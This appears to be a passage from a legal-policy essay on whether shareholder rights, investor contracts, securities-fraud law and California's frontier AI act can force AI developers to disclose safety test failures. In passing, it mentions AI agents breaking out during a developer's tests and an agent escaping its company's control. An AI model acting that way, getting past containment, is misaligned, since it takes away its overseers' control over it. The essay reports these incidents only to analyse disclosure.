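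The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, uses its one Class T share to elect four of the seven directors (The Tech Portal). The founders' votes dominate the election of the other three. The board's safety and risk committee consists of Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official (Reuters).

The trust is probably better placed than any shareholder to demand safety information, because it can replace directors who do not provide it. Its trustees have a duty to the company's public mission and no reason to protect the share price. But no securities rule requires them to publish what they learn, and outsiders will mostly have to judge the trust by whom it appoints. The founders can also lose control. If fewer than three of them remain in Founder LLC for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins,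 after which Anthropic cancels the Class F share, according to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*.

Anthropic's technology partners have almost no say because their Class N shares carry no votes except where the law requires them. Amazon and Google each own stakes worth more than $100 billion at the offering price. AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC bought another $26 billion of shares in a private sale alongside the listing.

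Elon Musk controls 85.1 percent of the votes at SpaceX because he holds 93.6 percent of its Class B shares, which have ten votes each. If he voted against a proposal for a report on the safety of SpaceX's Grok AI models, it would get less than 15 percent of the vote even if every other shareholder supported it. Nobody can remove him as chief executive or chairman without his agreement, and the arrangement has no end date. The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents large pension funds, wants companies to end such special shares within seven to fifteen years of listing.

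### Inspecting a company's records

Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law lets any shareholder with a proper purpose ask to inspect a company's books and records, regardless of who has voting control. Investigating possible wrongdoing counts as a proper purpose if the shareholder has some credible evidence of it. If the company refuses, a Delaware court can order the inspection.

Shareholders have used this right to learn about danger to the public. After two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, pension funds used section 220 to obtain tens of thousands of internal documents. They then sued the directors on the company's behalf, citing board minutes and emails to argue that no board committee had been responsible for aircraft safety and that the directors had not regularly discussed it. In 2021 a judge let the main claims proceed, and the directors' insurers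 later paid $237.5 million to settle. The Delaware suit over Meta's privacy failures also began with an inspection.

Delaware narrowed shareholders' right to inspect company records in March 2025. Shareholders can now normally see only certain formal documents, including board minutes, materials that directors received for their decisions, and recent financial statements. They usually can't get emails unless the company failed to keep proper minutes, or they show a compelling need and clear evidence that the emails are essential. The company can also require them to keep the records confidential.

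Suppose Northmere is a Delaware company and a shareholder suspects that its board ignored the failed security tests. If management showed the directors a slide on the 31 failures before they approved a new release, the shareholder can probably get the slide. The engineers' written message to the chief executive would normally stay private. A company that keeps bad results from its board therefore has less to hand over. But the lack of any report to the board would be useful evidence against the directors, whose duties include having some system for learning about the company's most serious risks. The Boeing case depended on a similar lack of reporting to the board.

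Anthropic's shareholders could ask for the minutes of its safety and risk committee, but they would need credible evidence of mismanagement or illegal conduct. The four break-ins during the company's tests might supply it, unless they suggest only an accident. Confidentiality is the bigger obstacle. A shareholder who obtains the minutes may have to keep them secret unless they become part of a lawsuit, and even then the company can ask the court to black out trade secrets.

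OpenAI's business arm is also a Delaware corporation, so its shareholders have the same right in principle. However, private companies often ask staff to give it up in return for shares. SpaceX's shareholders depend on Texas law, which since 2025 has also excluded most emails and text messages.

### What private backers can ask for

Investors in a private company usually obtain information by contract. The standard American agreement gives larger investors annual and quarterly accounts, a budget, and the right to visit the company and question its managers. It lets the company withhold trade secrets and requires investors to keep what they learn confidential. Its terms concern finances and do not mention safety tests.

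An investor putting $1 billion into an AI developer could demand more, such as every internal safety report before release, or immediate notice if the company lost control of an agent. Whether the company would agree depends on how badly it needs the money. Investors had little leverage in March 2026, when OpenAI raised $122 billion. They probably had more in December, when the company had cut both the amount it was seeking and its valuation.

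Technology companies that invest in AI developers get more information than ordinary investors, because they also supply the computing power and sell the models. Federal Trade Commission staff reported in January 2025 that partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers, including Microsoft's with OpenAI and those of Amazon and Google with Anthropic, gave the cloud companies access to sensitive technical and business information that others might not have. But these partners have strong reasons to keep quiet, because publishing an alarming test result would hurt their customer, their investment and their sales. Sales through the cloud marketplaces of partners such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft accounted for about 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue, and Anthropic has committed $895.4 billion to purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure.

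Some investors negotiate the right to send a non-voting observer to board meetings. The company can usually ask observers to leave when directors discuss legal advice or a conflict of interest. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI by November 2023, but it learned only shortly before the announcement that the board was dismissing Sam Altman. It then obtained an observer seat, which it gave up in July 2024 while competition regulators were examining the partnership.

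Even a full seat on the board does not guarantee good information. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to dismiss Altman, said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. She also said Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes on several occasions. OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, responded by citing the WilmerHale review of the dismissal, but did not address whether the board had received accurate information.

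### Do diversified funds want the risks known?

Some investors have a financial reason to care about the harm a company does to others. An index fund or a large pension fund holds shares in nearly every listed company, so it loses money when one of them damages the others. Legal scholars such as Madison Condon and Jeffrey Gordon have made this argument, mostly about climate change, and call such funds "universal owners" or "systematic stewards".

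Suppose a fund owns 5 percent of every listed company. An AI developer cuts short its safety testing to release a model early, which adds $100 billion to the developer's value. This also creates a 1 percent chance of an accident that would wipe $20 trillion off the value of other listed companies, an expected loss of $200 billion. The fund gains $5 billion on the developer but expects to lose $10 billion on its other holdings, so it would prefer longer testing. If the chance of an accident is 0.1 percent, its expected loss is only $1 billion, and it gains overall from the early release. The fund needs the test results to know which case it is in.

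The fund would also have reason to want the results published. It cannot escape a risk to the whole market by selling one company's shares, and it cannot fix the problem alone, but regulators, customers and competitors might if they knew about it. Norway's fund comes close to behaving this way. It owns about 1.5 percent of the world's listed shares, and it usually publishes its votes five days before a meeting, which is how the press knew of its support for the Alphabet proposal.

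Most large funds have behaved differently. BlackRock supported 47 percent of environmental and social proposals in the 2021 season and less than 2 percent in 2025. Vanguard supported none of the roughly 400 it considered in 2024. Both say that many recent proposals were poorly targeted or asked for things that companies already did. This is partly true, because the number of narrow and politically motivated proposals rose over the same years. Politics and regulation also changed. In February 2025 the SEC's staff warned that a large investor that presses a company too hard, for example by tying its votes for directors to a change in policy, could lose the right to report its holdings on a simpler form. BlackRock and Vanguard then briefly suspended their meetings with companies.

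A fund manager's own business also weakens its incentive to research AI risk. A manager of index funds earns a small fee on the assets it manages, so it gains when AI shares rise and bears little of the loss if something goes wrong years later. It competes mainly on price, and a rival that spends nothing on AI safety research benefits equally from any improvement in safety. The manager would also find the 1 percent accident in the example much harder to establish than climate damage, on which it can consult decades of published science.

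Private answers also create a problem for funds that trade. Regulation FD, the rule against selective disclosure, allows a company to tell an investor something material if the investor agrees to keep it secret. But an investor who then trades on the information may commit insider trading. Many fund managers would rather not be told about a dangerous test result, because they might have to stop trading the shares until the news became public, without being able to explain why.

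The universal-owner argument therefore explains what diversified funds ought to want better than it explains what they do. Exxon's shareholders brought out the most information when they asked the company to publish something, as in 2014 and 2017, and had enough support to make refusal awkward. Institutions that finance AI developers can do the same in a private funding round by asking the company to publish its safety tests as well as share them with investors. None of OpenAI's large backers appears to have announced such a condition.

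## Does investor fraud law fit harms that fall on the public?

Shareholders of American companies often sue over harm to other people. An oil rig explodes or a drug turns out to be dangerous, the share price falls, and investors say the company should have told them about the danger. Matt Levine, a Bloomberg columnist, calls this "everything is securities fraud". In a longer version, which the law firm Cooley (2021) quoted, he counts contributing to global warming as securities fraud.

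Matt Levine is partly joking when he says that everything is securities fraud. In *Is Murder Securities Fraud?*, Levine (2025) conceded that a bad event is fraud only if the company lied to investors about it, but said he could find a lawsuit over almost any bad event, even if nobody seemed to have lied. He has said that such cases are easy to bring and the damages can be very large (What Goes Up's *Matt Levine on Why 'Everything Is Securities Fraud'*).

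For *Is Everything Securities Fraud?*, Strauss (2022) read almost 500 class actions that investors had filed between 2010 and 2015 and asked who had suffered most directly. In about one in six, it was someone other than the shareholders, such as patients or workers. Judges were roughly 20 percent less likely to dismiss these suits than the others, and their average settlement was more than twice as large.

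### The case for using it

Rule 10b-5 covers a lie about an AI agent's tests as well as a lie about a gold mine, because fraud rules do not name particular hazards. A legislature writing a safety law, by contrast, first has to define the danger, and often does so only after an accident.

Fraud law can also carry heavier penalties than safety law. In April 2010 an explosion at a West Virginia coal mine killed 29 miners. Prosecutors later charged Don Blankenship, who had run the mine's owner, Massey Energy, with conspiring to break safety rules and with misleading investors about the company's compliance. In 2015 a jury convicted him of the safety conspiracy, a misdemeanour with a maximum sentence of one year, but acquitted him of securities fraud, which carried up to 20 years. The fraud charge was harder to prove, but fraud law also let Massey's shareholders bring a separate claim, which they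 settled for $265 million.

In about a fifth of Strauss's cases with outside victims, shareholders recovered money but neither the victims nor a regulator did. In one of these cases, investors alleged that Invacare, a maker of medical equipment, had ignored repeated government warnings about problems that included hospital beds catching fire. The shareholders got $11 million, and Strauss found no lawsuit by patients over the same conduct. But the median settlement in this group was only $3.2 million, and scholars often treat settlements of about that size as payments to end a weak case.

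The law lets companies keep some information private to encourage innovation, but Donald Langevoort, a law professor at Georgetown, sees no comparable benefit in letting them hide a looming disaster (*Disasters and Disclosures*, 2019). He also thinks the distinction between financial and non-financial risks is false, because serious environmental and social risks affect share prices.

The most persuasive argument for using investor-fraud law is that a company must be able to support what it tells the public. Exxon may be an example. If the May 2014 note to its top executives gave the real reason for raising its internal carbon cost, the company changed its planning to match what it had told shareholders. But its Alberta planners soon adopted a method that avoided the higher figures.

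How much support a company needs for a general assurance depends a good deal on the judge. In November 2015 a dam holding mining waste collapsed in Brazil and killed 19 people. Its owners, Vale and BHP Billiton, had told investors that they put safety first, and investors alleged that both companies had known the dam was at risk. Two judges in the same New York court ruled on the suits within months of each other. The judge in the Vale case called the general safety statements puffery but let claims over more specific statements about reducing risk continue. The judge in the BHP case thought the company had stressed safety so often that investors might reasonably have relied on its assurances. Langevoort found little difference between the two companies' statements.

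### The case against it

Ann Lipton, a law professor at the University of Colorado, thinks the system serves the wrong audience. People ask companies about pollution, privacy or the treatment of workers partly because they care about those things for their own sake. But *Mixed Company* (Lipton, 2018) argues that they have to find a financial "hook" before securities law will help them. Fund managers often can't admit to wider motives either, because many lawyers think pension law requires managers to pursue returns alone. The resulting lawsuit can be about something other than the danger, which is why the judge in New York's case said he was deciding a securities case, not a climate case.

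Lipton (2022), in *Corporate Reporting*, describes the theory behind this system, in which companies pursue profit and society makes harmful behaviour unprofitable through fines, lost customers and staff who leave for better employers. The theory depends on outsiders finding out about the harm and being able to penalise the company for it.

The money from an investor suit also goes to people who may have gained from the risk. If a company saves money by neglecting safety, its shareholders benefit until something goes wrong, while the people living nearby only face the danger. Strauss thinks the suits could even work as a kind of insurance, because shareholders who expect a settlement if the company is caught have less reason to press managers about danger to others. She does not show that investors reason this way, and most would still lose far more in a disaster than they could recover.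 Many also hold shares in hundreds of companies, so they pay for some settlements and receive others, and lawyers take part of the money each time.

Defenders can answer that the SEC and prosecutors also act against individual executives, whose penalties shareholders do not pay. Langevoort suggests that funds with social or environmental standards could leave the class action and sue on their own. A fund might ask for its money back if it could prove that it would never have bought the shares had it known the truth.

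Lipton's other objection is that the SEC, whose task is to protect investors and keep markets working, has no special ability to set rules for reporting on social questions. An SEC lawyer can tell whether a company misreported a test result, but would find it much harder to judge whether the test was any good, or whether a model's bad behaviour in an artificial setting predicts what it will do in use.

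A specialist agency can help with this. Since 2004 the Food and Drug Administration has had a procedure for telling the SEC when a drug company appears to have misdescribed its dealings with the agency. In Strauss's data, about 88 percent of the suits with outside victims involved a government inquiry, usually by an agency other than the SEC, so investors tend to rely on specialists who have already started investigating. Where no specialist regulator exists, investors lack much of the evidence these suits usually use.

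### A 1 percent chance of losing $200 billion

The test from *Basic* weighs an uncertain event's likelihood against its size. To see how it treats a remote disaster, suppose an AI developer worth $1.5 trillion privately estimates a 1 percent chance that its new model will cause an accident costing the company $200 billion. The expected loss is $2 billion, which is about 0.13 percent of the company's value, or 13 cents on a $100 share.

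The Supreme Court set no threshold, and a judge does not have to multiply the chance of an accident by the size of the loss. Some investors would want to know about even a small chance of losing 13 percent of the company's value. But accountants often start by assuming that an error of less than 5 percent is immaterial, although the SEC's staff warned in 1999 against relying on that figure alone. Five percent of this company's value would be $75 billion, and the expected loss would reach that only if the accident had a 37.5 percent chance of happening. A 0.13 percent change would also be hard to distinguish from the share price's ordinary daily movements. However, according to a November 2026 headline listed by Columbia Law School, a federal appeals court has said that materiality may not require the price to move.

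If the accident would happen in ten years, a discount rate of 10 percent cuts the expected loss further, to about $770 million. Langevoort makes the same point about distant risks in general, and adds that intent is harder to prove when everything still looks normal.

The public's losses follow a different pattern. The table uses the same company and the same 1 percent chance.

| Harm to outsiders | What the company loses | Expected harm to outsiders | Expected loss to shareholders | Share of company's value |
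|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | $200 billion | $2 billion | $2 billion | 0.13% |
| $200 billion | $10 billion | $2 billion | $0.1 billion | 0.007% |
| $5 trillion | $1.5 trillion | $50 billion | $15 billion | 1% |
| $50 trillion | $1.5 trillion | $500 billion | $15 billion | 1% |

In the second row, the victims can recover only a small part of their losses, perhaps because they cannot prove which company's model hurt them. The danger is just as serious as in the first row, but shareholders have almost no reason to care. In the last two rows, the accident destroys the company. Shareholders cannot lose more than their shares are worth, so an accident ten times as bad would not increase their losses.

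This arithmetic leaves out how other people would react to the news. Suppose that publishing the 1 percent estimate would create a 20 percent chance of regulators banning a product that accounts for $300 billion of the company's value. The expected loss from the ban would be $60 billion, which is 4 percent of the company's value and thirty times the expected loss from the accident. An investor could reasonably call that material. Investor-fraud law therefore works better where regulators or customers would act on the information than where they have no power to do so.

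### When the accident happens

When a company's share price falls sharply after an accident, investors may not be able to recover most of the loss. In 2010 the Deepwater Horizon oil rig, which BP was leasing, exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing eleven workers. Investors who had bought BP shares before the explosion said the company had exaggerated its safety measures, and they asked for damages based on how far the price fell afterwards.

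In *Ludlow v. BP* (2015), a federal appeals court upheld a decision not to let investors who bought BP stock before the Deepwater Horizon explosion sue as a class. BP had allegedly hidden the risk of an accident, but the price fell because the accident happened. The investors had overpaid by at most as much as the price would have dropped if the true risk had been known. They argued that some of them would not have bought at all, but the court could not tell which ones. It did allow a class for investors who bought after the explosion, when BP had allegedly understated how fast the oil was escaping.

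The same reasoning would limit claims against the AI developer. If the $200 billion accident happened, a $100 share would fall by about $13.33. An investor who had bought before the accident without knowing about the 1 percent estimate would have overpaid by only 13 cents. Some courts have been more generous to investors, and Langevoort describes the law on damages as confused. But he agrees that damages in a class action should reflect only how much the fraud distorted the price.

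Investors would recover even less after a catastrophe that wrecked the whole economy. If the developer's accident caused the market to drop 60 percent and its own shares to drop 65 percent, an expert would subtract the market's fall and attribute only about 5 percentage points to the company. Investors could argue that the company caused the market's fall too, but they would have to prove it, and they would need a court that was still functioning to hear the case.

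Defrauded shareholders would also need a company that could pay them. American bankruptcy law ranks their claims alongside the shares, behind the company's lenders and the people it injured. That is fair to the victims, but it means a bankrupt developer would probably pay its shareholders nothing. In the worst cases nobody would be left to sue. The prospect of a later investor suit therefore gives executives almost no extra reason to prevent the largest accidents. Only the SEC or prosecutors could give them one, by acting on evidence of a lie before an accident happens.

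### Warnings that cover everything

Travis Dyer, Mark Lang and Lorien Stice-Lawrence found in 2017 that American annual reports had become longer, more repetitive and less specific between 1996 and 2013. Risk factors were one of three topics that accounted for nearly all the extra length. Anthropic's prospectus, with 93 pages of risks, follows the same trend.

Specific warnings can hurt a company's share price. Langevoort cites a 2017 study by Edward Morse and colleagues, which found that investors often took a company's discussion of cyberattacks as a sign of unusual trouble, and that share prices reacted worse than at companies that avoided the subject. Langevoort also cites research suggesting that elite securities lawyers help clients avoid disclosing information the clients would rather keep private. Strauss concludes that a company's safest course is usually to be very vague about a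 danger or to say nothing.

The long lists of risks do carry some information. A 2014 study led by John Campbell found that companies facing more risk wrote more about it, and that investors took the information into account. Vague language does not always protect a company either. According to *Nobody Can Read the Prospectus* (Levine, 2026), companies do not often win by pointing to a warning deep in their annual report. But a reader will rarely learn from a risk factor whether a laboratory's latest test went badly.

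### Research that companies avoid

Investor-fraud law mostly punishes people who knew the truth, so it can reward companies for not finding out. Northmere is at legal risk because its engineers tested the bill-paying agent and wrote down the failures. If it had run no tests and said nothing about testing, it could have sold its shares with little risk of a fraud claim. Courts treat deliberately ignoring an obvious danger as recklessness, but investors would have to show that the danger was obvious.

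In 2012, Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell compared two rules for disclosing product risks. In their model, a company that must publish whatever it finds has less reason to investigate than one that can keep bad results private. Investor-fraud law falls somewhere between the two, since a company can keep a finding private but takes a legal risk if it keeps making reassuring statements.

There is little direct evidence. According to Meta employees, the company's lawyers restricted research after Haugen's leak, but the lawyers also had privacy law and suits by families to worry about. Studies that a company never carried out leave few traces, so researchers would struggle to count them even with access to internal records. Anthropic is a partial counterexample because it published a detailed risk report and disclosed a fourth break-in within three months of its listing. It may have decided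 that investors and customers would punish secrecy more than bad results. Many other companies have less reason to take that view because their reputations do not rest on safety research.

### More careful public claims

There is better evidence that legal risk changes what companies say in public, though one of the clearest examples comes from outside securities law. In June 2024, Canada amended its competition law to require companies to have proper support for environmental claims. Pathways Alliance, a group of oil sands producers that included Exxon's subsidiary Imperial Oil, promptly removed almost everything from its website, saying the new rules were too uncertain.

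That may have stopped some misleading advertising, but it also removed statements that outsiders could have checked. Investor-fraud law can have the same effect on AI developers. If a company deletes "we test every model before release", the sentence can't mislead investors, but nobody can hold the company to it. Langevoort thinks this danger is easy to exaggerate, especially for long-term risks, because investors rarely win suits over events many years away. Still, a cautious lawyer reading the BHP decision might advise a company to mention safety less often.

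### What a direct duty would add

In her 2019 article, *Not Everything Is About Investors*, Lipton proposed designing disclosure for the public. Workers, competitors, regulators and local communities have long used securities filings, but she argued that they are losing this source of information as large companies find it easier to stay private. Reformers called for companies to report to the public in the early twentieth century and again in the 1970s. Both times the result was reporting for investors, on the assumption that investors would stand in for everyone else.

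Strauss prefers to keep the investor system but expand it by requiring companies to disclose catastrophic operational risks, how likely they think each one is, and how they reached that estimate. She thinks companies might need some legal protection before they would give these estimates, because even honest ones can be wrong.

A direct duty would depend on what the company had found and how many people it could hurt. Nobody would have to show that the company had sold shares, made a misleading statement or lost value. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, imposes some duties of this kind on developers of the most computing-intensive AI models. Large developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks and summarize for the state the risks from models they use internally. They normally have 15 days to report a critical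 safety incident.

The act defines a catastrophic risk by the harm to people and property, with a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Damage of $1 billion would be less than 0.1 percent of the value of a $1.5 trillion company, so its investors might not care about it. The act also forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, even if no investor hears them. But the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and the incident reports go to a state office and are exempt from public records requests.

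A similar law for every AI product could require Northmere to report its 31 failures within days of finding them, even if it was private and had told investors nothing. The law would probably also have to require testing, to avoid rewarding companies that do not look for failures. American drug law requires both, since a company cannot sell a new drug until it has run trials and given the results to the regulator.

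Companies can also ignore a duty to report. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 requires chemical companies to tell the Environmental Protection Agency immediately about evidence of a substantial risk to health. In 1981 DuPont found that PFOA, a chemical it used to make Teflon, had passed from a pregnant worker to her baby, but did not tell the agency. The agency learned of this about twenty years later from a lawyer who had obtained DuPont's documents by suing the company on behalf of people living near its factory. DuPont settled with the agency in 2005 for $16.5 million, without admitting liability.
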